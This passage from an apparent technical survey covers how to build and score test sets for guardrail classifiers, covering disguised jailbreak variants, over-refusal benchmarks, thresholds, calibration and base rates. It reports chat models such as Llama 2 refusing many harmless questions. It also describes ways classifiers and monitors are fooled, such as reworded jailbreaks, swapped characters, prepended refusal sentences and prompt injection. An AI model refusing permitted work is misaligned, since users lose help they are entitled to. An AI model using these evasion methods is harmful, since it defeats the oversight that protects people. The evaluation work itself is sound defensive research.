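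Automatic similarity scores don't reliably show whether an altered text has kept its meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) found on manual review that only 11% of its altered texts had done so, a much worse result than the automatic scores had indicated. One alteration turned a professional athlete into a professional maid. A score based on overall similarity can miss this change because nearly every word of the sentence stayed the same.

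Most of these methods swap single words, and current language models paraphrase far better. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used one model to paraphrase chatbot answers and a judge model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. This takes little work, but the judge may miss the same shifts in meaning that the paraphrasing model missed. Veiled requests are even harder to produce automatically. Bassani and Sanchez wrote theirs by hand because they found that automatic methods often changed what was being requested.

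### Could the protected model understand it?

A variant of a harmful prompt may be clear to a careful human reader, but it is useless to an attacker if the main model can't interpret it. The simplest check is to send the variant to the main model and read the reply. A relevant answer, or a refusal that mentions the actual request, shows that the model interpreted the variant correctly. If the reply is off topic, the variant poses little danger with that model, though a more capable successor may interpret it correctly.

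Checking whether a model understands a rewritten prompt is much easier than checking whether an attack succeeded. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, factually correct, properly ordered and complete enough to use. That standard suits a test of the whole system. A relevant answer is enough to justify including a rewritten prompt in a classifier's test set, since a model can understand a request and still get the facts wrong.

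In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), rewording seems to have weakened the attacks. GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like known attacks in a database. Only 48 of the reworded prompts got past all the input checks, and 20 of those (42%) worked on the main model, compared with about 71% of the original prompts that got past the checks. The paper suggests that the rewording may have removed features that made the jailbreaks effective, though the numbers are small.

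Human review catches many of these problems, but each usable item in Adversarial GLUE required about 50 judgements, because five annotators reviewed each text and one text in ten was kept. A builder can save some of that effort by labelling each finished variant from scratch instead of asking whether it matches its seed, since a variant that is no longer harmful can then stay in the dataset as a safe item.

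### WildGuardMix

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) took this approach for the test portion of WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 labelled examples that combines plain and disguised prompts. They began with harmful and harmless plain prompts written by language models. To find realistic disguises, they used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out possibly harmful messages from two large collections of real chats. GPT-4 then separated what each user wanted from the tactic they used to get it. Each disguised prompt in the dataset combines two to seven of these tactics, drawn at random.

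The team disguised harmless prompts in the same way. The table gives the number of synthetic prompts of each kind in the training set.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Disguised | 15,778 | 15,750 |

Half of the disguised prompts are harmless, so a classifier can't reduce its training errors by treating disguise as a sign of danger. The training set also contains real user messages and human-written prompts from older datasets.

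For the test set, WildGuardTest, three annotators answered three questions about each of 1,725 prompts and responses. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. They labelled finished prompts without matching plain versions, so when a classifier misses a disguised prompt, the test can't show whether the disguise caused the miss.

Training on disguised prompts helped WildGuard classify them. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 85.6 on plain prompts and 46.1 on disguised ones, while WildGuard scored 91.7 and 85.5. When Rao and colleagues left the synthetic disguised prompts out of the training data, WildGuard's score on disguised prompts fell to 77.1. The synthetic prompts therefore account for about 8 points of its 39-point lead over Llama Guard 2 on disguised prompts. Much of the rest probably comes from training on the same policy and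 the same style of prompt as the test.

Later classifiers have the same advantage. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained their CoLaGuard classifier on a collection of 127,000 examples that includes WildGuard's training data and was also used to train the earlier GuardReasoner. On the prompts in WildGuardTest, CoLaGuard 8B scores 89.4, GuardReasoner 8B 89.2, WildGuard 88.9 and Llama Guard 3 68.5. The first three differ in design but score within a point of one another, which suggests that the shared data matters more than the design, or that noisy labels keep all three from scoring higher.

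They can also learn the same faulty patterns. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Half were refusals, and every refusal was labeled "harmless". Each label may be right, but a classifier trained only on these examples can learn that refusal wording makes a response safe, whatever else the response contains.

To test this, the researchers inserted stock refusal sentences at the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard had flagged only 67% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest. The refusal sentences changed its label to "harmless" for about 38% of all the harmful responses, more than half of those it had flagged. Sentences that expressed no refusal changed fewer than 1% of labels. For two classifiers trained on NVIDIA's Aegis2 data, which has a wider variety of safe responses,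 the refusal sentences changed about 5% of labels, hardly more than the other sentences did.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The most familiar safe controls are plainly written questions that contain alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten reasons a harmless question might sound dangerous. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, or a painful event in history.

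XSTest was designed for chat models. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a game, often after acknowledging the context. The researchers call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts more to particular words and phrases than to what the user is asking. The same questions can test guardrail classifiers by counting flags instead of refusals, and Artificial Analysis still uses XSTest to compare guardrail models.

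In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered XSTest too easy for newer models because Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its prompts. They automated prompt writing to get 80,000 prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful seeds in each of ten categories, then rewrote each seed into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe.

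The model often rewrote prompts badly, either moving the harmful request into a film or story or adding a word like "legal" or "safe" without otherwise changing it. Cui and colleagues told it to avoid both and gave it five good examples. Some harmful prompts still came through, so the vote was necessary.

The vote was nearly as accurate overall as human experts (93% against 94%), but it let through 16% of the harmful prompts, twice the experts' rate. Hired workers did worse than the models because they often lacked the specialist knowledge to judge a prompt. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful, or roughly 1,450 out of 80,000. The researchers say the actual share before the vote was lower.

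A labelling error rate below 2% is tolerable in the full dataset. It could be a bigger problem in the hard subset, which contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so those mislabelled as harmless may be concentrated there. The pipeline also readmits some prompts that failed the vote if a model without safety training gives them a harmless answer. That is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, because harmful prompts often get harmless answers too.

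### Pairs that differ by a few words

XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

The idea comes from contrast sets, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed for language tests in general. To build one, an expert makes small edits to a test item, usually changing the correct answer. A variant of a harmful prompt, by contrast, may be worded very differently while the correct verdict stays the same. A dataset with both can test whether a classifier's verdict changes when, and only when, the correct verdict does.

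Gardner and colleagues measure consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. Consistency is much harder to inflate than accuracy. A classifier that reacts only to the word "kill" would flag both questions in the example above, so on a test made of such pairs its accuracy would be 50% but its consistency would be zero.

They recommend that a dataset's own builders write the edits without looking at any model's output, so that the test isn't tailored to one model's mistakes. About a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 items for many of the ten datasets they tried. That takes less work than screening altered texts, of which nine in ten may be unusable. But a contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits, so it can reveal weaknesses in a classifier but can't prove that there are none. Bassani and Sanchez say the same of their 100 harmful prompts.

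### Harmless prompts in the same disguise

Bassani and Sanchez found that IBM's Granite Guardian models tend to flag odd spelling. XSTest and contrast sets can't reveal this because they are normally written in ordinary English. The table gives Bassani and Sanchez's figures for Granite Guardian 3 2B, tested on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. In the altered versions, similar-looking characters replace some of the letters.

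| | Plain spelling | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts missed | 1% | 0% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 3% | 99% |

The classifier flags practically everything with replaced characters, but only the bottom-right cell shows this. The first row alone makes the classifier look almost perfect, and adding plain safe prompts makes it look even better, since its false alarm rate on them is 3%. A classifier that could recognize harmful content in the altered text would have error rates close to those for plain spelling.

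An operator might still accept this behaviour, since few customers write harmless questions with replaced characters. False alarms caused by typing errors are harder to accept, because such errors are common among people writing in a second language or on a phone. False alarms matter more when real users often write that way, so evaluations need to report results for each alteration separately.

The right label can also be unclear. Suppose someone puts a harmless cooking question inside a framing that tells the chatbot to ignore its rules. The prompt is safe under a policy that covers only harmful content, but unsafe under one that also forbids attempts to get around the safeguards. Bassani and Sanchez found that classifiers often flagged such prompts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers had overfitted or some of the framings were themselves harmful. Spelling changes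 don't create this ambiguity, because no reasonable policy forbids misspelling a harmless question.

Harmless prompts that look like attacks are most informative when each is paired with a version that lacks the suspicious wording. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined filters for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that an AI system reads. Lakera Guard flagged 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. When the researchers removed those words from the 113 prompts, the filter still flagged 47.7%, so the words explain only about 11 points of the 49-point difference, and something else about the prompts explains the rest. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, removing the words cut the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, so they accounted for most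 of the increase.

### Whether to publish the harmful variants

Publishing a dataset lets other people check its labels, test new classifiers on it and train better ones. Feng and colleagues could find the refusal problem only because WildGuardMix was public. Publication can also lead to fixes. After an early version of the XSTest paper and other criticism, the Llama 2 team dropped the instructions that had made the model so quick to refuse.

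A file of disguised requests that get past popular classifiers is also useful to attackers. Bassani and Sanchez are keeping their materials private and may share them once researchers have largely fixed the weaknesses. Rao and colleagues planned to require users to accept terms of agreement to get WildGuardMix, which makes it harder to obtain but can't stop a determined person from misusing it.

The protection gained by withholding altered prompts depends on the type of alteration. Anyone can write a script that adds typing errors, and many framings are already on public forums, so withholding these protects very little. Handwritten veiled requests and text found by automated search take skill or computing power to produce, so publishing them would save an attacker real work. But withholding them also means that nobody outside the team can check, for example, whether Bassani and Sanchez's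 veiled prompts kept their meaning, or test a newer classifier on the same prompts.

Contamination is a separate reason for holding test items back, and it applies to harmless prompts as well. It can happen even if a developer copies no test items. Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten types, then used XSTest questions, with new responses, as one of their tests. WildGuard's good score on that test partly reflects its training on similar kinds of question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* advises organisations to test guardrails on held-out adversarial prompts and not to rely on published benchmark scores.

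A reasonable compromise is to publish the policy, the scripts for simple alterations, most of the safe controls and a sample of the harmful variants, and to let vetted researchers inspect the rest. The builder would hold out some items of every kind, including safe controls, because developers could train their classifiers to avoid false alarms on the public ones. Even a held-out set becomes less reliable if developers test against it repeatedly and adjust their classifiers to the scores. Cui and colleagues plan to keep updating OR-Bench through their automated pipeline. Updates help against memorisation, but new prompts from the same pipeline will tend to resemble the old ones, and the labels in each batch need checking again.

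## Scoring a classifier on the dataset

Most guardrail classifiers can score each item, and the software flags the items that score above a threshold. A classifier's miss rate therefore depends on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones, so a developer can make either error rate look good by letting the other get worse.

For an LLM-based classifier such as Llama Guard, the score is usually calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the possible verdicts. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.75. These classifiers normally return only a verdict, with a fixed threshold, as *TWGuard* (2026) notes,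 so an evaluator who wants to try another threshold has to extract the probabilities.

### Comparing miss rates at the same false alarm rate

In this invented example, classifier A catches more unsafe items than classifier B when both use a threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10% | 8% |
| B | 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| A | 0.9 | 30% | 1% |

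But A raises eight times as many false alarms. When A's threshold is 0.9, it has the same false alarm rate as B but misses more unsafe items, so an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false alarm rate should choose B. To make this comparison, an evaluator sorts the safe items by score and sets the threshold so that, say, 10 out of 1,000 score above it. The miss rate is then the share of unsafe items that score below the threshold.

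The safest way to score a classifier is to count its verdicts at the actual threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked published results for several classifiers whose evaluation software had estimated the rates by interpolating between other thresholds. For one classifier, the software reported a false alarm rate of 50%, but counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, which measures only how often an unsafe item scores above a safe one. A classifier can have a high AUC and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose every unsafe item scores higher than 94% of safe items but lower than the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but at a false alarm rate of 5% the classifier catches no unsafe items.

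*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly this. It used twelve families of jailbreak to test detectors that read the main model's internal activations. With Llama 2 as the main model, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on one family. It caught only 11.4% of those attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, but all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. An average across families can hide poor detection of one family. With Llama 3, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average but only 0.2% of the attacks in that same family. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, no activation-based detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any of the four main models.

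A threshold that works on test prompts may also fail on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat's real users, depending on the main model. The calibration set's small size (200 prompts) doesn't explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms. The harmless prompts used to set a threshold should come from the kind of traffic the classifier will receive.

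Updating the main model can also shift the false alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a linear probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the model that the probe read. In the worst of 18 cases, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC moved by less than 0.006. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without any new labels. Those prompts need protection, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

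Some classifiers produce almost no intermediate scores, which leaves little room to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. By the time it reached the verdict, little uncertainty remained, and 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of safe items get the top score, no threshold can separate them from unsafe items with the same score. The paper tested only one reasoning classifier and promotes a rival design, so other reasoning classifiers may behave better.

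### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters when people or software act on the confidence, such as by sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The rival design in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* is fairly well calibrated. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it kept the more confident half of its verdicts and passed the rest on.

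The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

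Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine LLM-based classifiers. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which their accuracy didn't justify.

On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8%. An F1 that high means at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. By this arithmetic, the rest comes from underconfidence, a much less dangerous fault in which verdicts are right more often than their scores imply.

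The standard way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It lowered Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses by only two percentage points, from 24.0% to 22.0%, perhaps because the researchers chose the constant using XSTest and then applied it to very different datasets. With two possible verdicts, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the miss rate at a given false alarm rate.

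Another repair, contextual calibration, measures the classifier's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This helped most classifiers on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Part of the problem seems to be that some classifiers score the prompt when they should score the response. Llama Guard 3 gave blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, although a blank response is harmless in both cases.

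A detector can have a good overall ECE and still be very badly calibrated on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors for prompt injection. On one set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The detector was confident that most of the attacks were harmless. Because attacks made up only 7% of the items, these mistakes had little effect on the overall ECE.

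Across all the detectors and attack types Biswas tried, the average confidence on missed attacks was at least 0.99. A reviewer who looked only at borderline scores would therefore see very few of those misses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a measure that would reveal this problem, the share of all items a classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. By its figures, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence is less reliable than that of the paper's own model.

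### How the share of unsafe items changes the score

The example classifier from the first section catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The table shows its scores on test sets with different shares of unsafe items. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that labels every item safe.

| Unsafe items | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if everything passes |
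|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 50% |
| 44% (as in XSTest) | 86.5% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 56% |
| 7% (as in ToxicChat) | 37.6% | 51.1% | 89.3% | 93% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 13.7% | 89.9% | 99% |

The classifier's error rates on safe and unsafe items are the same in every row, but its F1 falls from 84% to 14%. Its accuracy rises slightly because safe items, which it classifies more accurately, become more common. In the last two rows, the useless classifier has the higher accuracy.

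This affects published rankings such as the one by Artificial Analysis, which averages each classifier's F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest with equal weight. If the classifier in the table halved its false alarm rate to 5%, its F1 would rise by about 14 points on a set with ToxicChat's mix of harmful and safe content, but by less than 3 on one with XSTest's. The average can therefore depend heavily on false alarms in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also shows recall and the share of safe content allowed, which are more useful to an operator than the average.

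AUC doesn't have this problem, as Saito and Rehmsmeier showed in a 2015 paper cited in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026). The miss rate at a stated false alarm rate doesn't either, and it's the better headline figure because it describes a threshold that an operator could use.

### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic does. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

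| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94%. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the same classifier would flag 95 and 1, so 99% of its flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a general formula for this, which in the terms used here is:

precision = (harmful share × recall) / (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false alarm rate)

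For half the flags to be correct, the ratio of recall to false alarm rate must equal the ratio of harmless to harmful items. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that this ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1%. In the example it is 9,999, so a classifier with 95% recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%. Few public datasets contain enough harmless items to measure a rate that low.

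A score calibrated as a probability on a balanced test set is also miscalibrated when harmful conversations are rarer. On the balanced set, a score of 0.9 means that the odds of harm are 9 to 1. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same score implies odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

The classifier is still useful despite its low precision, because it reduces 1,000,000 conversations to about 10,000 that contain 95% of the harmful ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged conversations, since automatically banning 10,000 users to stop 95 would be indefensible. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about fraud, where a bank might accept many false alarms if each one only means calling a customer back before a large transfer.

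A second check helps because harm is about a hundred times more common among the flagged conversations than in the original traffic. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag about 90 of the harmful conversations and 100 of the harmless ones, raising precision from under 1% to 47%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the second classifier will often wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions as the first. Anthropic's two-stage system uses this kind of second check.

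### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Labeling a million real conversations by hand is impractical, so companies sometimes score a classifier that uses little compute against one that uses more. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, done at Anthropic in October 2026. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

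At a 1% false alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures are good evidence that a check that uses little compute can reproduce most of the flags from one that uses much more, especially the urgent ones. An operator who already trusts the stronger classifier can use self-assessment to cover far more traffic.

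The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by the stronger classifier that self-assessment also flagged. It isn't recall on all harmful conversations, because it leaves out those the stronger classifier missed. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, and self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. Its true recall could be anywhere from 62.4% to 82.4%, depending on how many of the other 200 it catches. The stronger classifier also raises false alarms, so some of the 22% that self-assessment did not flag may have been harmless.

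The 1% figure has the same limitation. When self-assessment flags a conversation that the stronger classifier passed, the flag counts as a false alarm even if the conversation is harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so at least some of the flags that existing tools disagreed with were correct.

Shared training can also inflate agreement. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the classifier used for scoring is Mythos Preview or a closely related model, it and Claude probably make some of the same mistakes, and part of their agreement only shows that Claude learned to imitate Mythos Preview. The article also reports that recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models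 to 96% for the largest. Larger models may understand harm better, or they may reproduce Mythos Preview's assessments more closely.

According to the article, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. Grouping helps detect rare harm because, if false alarms were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day would collect three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000. But false alarms also cluster. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses at work may trigger them every day.

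To learn how often either classifier is right, people have to label samples of the conversations that both flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged. With good estimates of recall and the false alarm rate, a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the true share of harmful conversations:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

*Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that the correction can't recover anything when the classifier flags nothing. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can also change the estimate greatly. In the example with 1,000,000 conversations, the formula correctly gives 100 harmful conversations if the operator knows the false alarm rate is 1%, but about 630 if the operator believes it is 0.95%.

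### Counting a seed as missed if any variant gets through

An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. The average miss rate over all variants doesn't capture this, so some evaluations use worst-case scoring, in which a seed prompt counts as missed if the classifier passes any of its variants. If each seed has ten variants and the classifier misses each one 5% of the time, independently, the share of seeds missed is:

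1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

With 50 variants it would be 92%. Worst-case figures are comparable only if the tests use the same number of variants, of similar kinds.

In practice, a classifier's errors on variants of the same seed aren't independent. If it misses 5% of prompts because it misses every variant of the same few seeds, the worst-case figure is also 5%. A dataset's builders should report both the average and the worst case, because the difference shows how much an attacker gains by rewording. When the difference is large, nearly any request can get through in some form. A small difference suggests that the classifier doesn't recognise particular subjects.

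Worst-case scoring magnifies labelling errors. Suppose rewriting made 5% of the variants harmless, but they kept their "unsafe" labels. A perfect classifier would correctly pass those variants, and if they were spread at random, 40% of seeds would count as missed. Worst-case scoring therefore requires builders to check each variant's meaning much more carefully than average scoring does.

For safe controls, the average is usually more relevant. A customer whose harmless question is flagged can reword it too, so a false alarm on one variant out of ten causes little trouble.

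Other all-or-nothing scores behave similarly. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The 120B model scored 46.3%, although its F1 on two ordinary test sets was about 80%. A classifier that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would also score 46%, so the low figure doesn't mean the model fails on most individual policies.

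For AI agents, *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe sequence of actions as caught if the guardrail intervenes at any step. Checking at every step raises the guardrail's recall, but it also raises the false alarm rate per task. If errors were independent, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt 9.6% of harmless ten-step tasks.

### How uncertain is the miss rate?

A classifier that misses none of 100 unsafe prompts may still have a true miss rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. Under the rule of three, when a test finds no errors in n independent items, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3/n.

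The same rule applies to false alarms. Anthropic reported that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic data and raised no false alarms, which the company said suggested that it wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. The classifier was right on 96.2% of all test items, which implies that about three-quarters of them were weapons queries. Only the remaining quarter could produce false alarms. If that quarter contained 100 items, the true false alarm rate could be 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

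Reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic can miss harmful conversations when they are rare. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations that the classifier passed and find nothing harmful, there could still be 3,000 harmful ones in every million it passes.

If a classifier misses 20 of 100 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 12% to 28%. If it misses 200 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%. But 1,000 prompts made from 100 seeds give a less precise estimate than 1,000 unrelated prompts. If the classifier's verdicts on variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 180 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 14% and 26%.

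Variants of the same seed are not independent, so evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in the miss rate by resampling seeds instead of individual prompts. With 100 seeds, they draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the miss rate on all the variants of the seeds drawn. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method, called a bootstrap, fails when there are no misses, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. The rule of three, which sets the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3/n, still works if n is the number of seeds. Zero misses on 1,000 variants of 100 seeds is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, not 0.3%.

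Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case in the attack data published with MTK. One family had 500 prompts, but all of them made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end, so the sample size counted by seed was one. The team therefore built a new set with 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% with Llama 2 and 0.7% with Llama 3. The new set confirmed the original result, which could not be established from variations on a single request.

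Randomness within a classifier adds uncertainty that resampling the prompts doesn't measure. MTK compares each prompt with a randomly drawn set of examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 random draws, MTK's detection rate for that attack family ranged from 0% to 100% with Mistral as the main model. By average AUC, the developers' published draw ranked second of 50 for Llama 2 and first for the other three models. The researchers don't speculate about how the developers picked it, but users who make a new draw should expect somewhat worse results.

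These ranges don't cover attacks missing from the dataset. A narrow range means only that the test would give a similar result on more prompts of the same kind.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a classifier is better than the last. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. A better score could be due to chance, and a paired test is the best way to check.

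Suppose an old classifier misses 100 of 500 unsafe prompts and a new one misses 80. The new version catches 30 prompts that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one caught. McNemar's test ignores the 460 prompts on which the two agree and asks whether the other 40 are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be:

(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the two versions were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of cases and reach 10 in fewer than 0.2%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of prompts would get a probability of about 10% and might wrongly dismiss the improvement.

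The result is meaningful only if both versions have the same false alarm rate, since a developer could gain 30 prompts by lowering the threshold. Running McNemar's test on the safe items shows whether false alarms have increased. The test assumes the items are independent. If most of the 30 gains are variants of three seeds, the evaluator should resample by seed and see how much the difference between the two miss rates varies.

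Leaderboards make many comparisons at once. Fifteen classifiers form 105 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Small gaps between neighbours usually mean little. On one moderation test, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9% and OpenAI's internal classifier 82.8%, and the company said the difference wasn't statistically significant.

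## Scores on standard and rewritten prompts

A classifier's score on rewritten prompts means little without its score on standard prompts, which varies a lot between benchmarks. Much of that variation comes from the labels and the test set-up rather than the classifiers.

### Fourteen open classifiers on one benchmark

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open models on 79,331 items in eight categories of harm. They rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. They don't report false alarm rates, so the rates below are calculated from their other figures. The table lists eight of the models, with Qwen3Guard in both of its modes.

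| Classifier | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 53% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 75% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT 110M | 84% | 10% |

Qwen3Guard comes first in the paper's ranking because Harsh and colleagues used strict mode, in which it flags nearly half of the safe items. In loose mode it would have come tenth. It does outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on this data, however. When both flag 7% of safe items, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the unsafe ones and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%.

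These are poor results for models that score above 80 on other benchmarks, and the labels are a large part of the reason. About 85% of the items, including all of the safe ones, are snippets of web text from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Their labels come from Perspective, the Google Jigsaw tool that misclassified most harmless negations in HateCheck. Harsh and colleagues counted a snippet as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. By their count, more than half of the snippets score between 0.4 and 0.6, so small differences in an automatic score decide most of the labels. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 increases WildGuard's recall from 74% to 87%.

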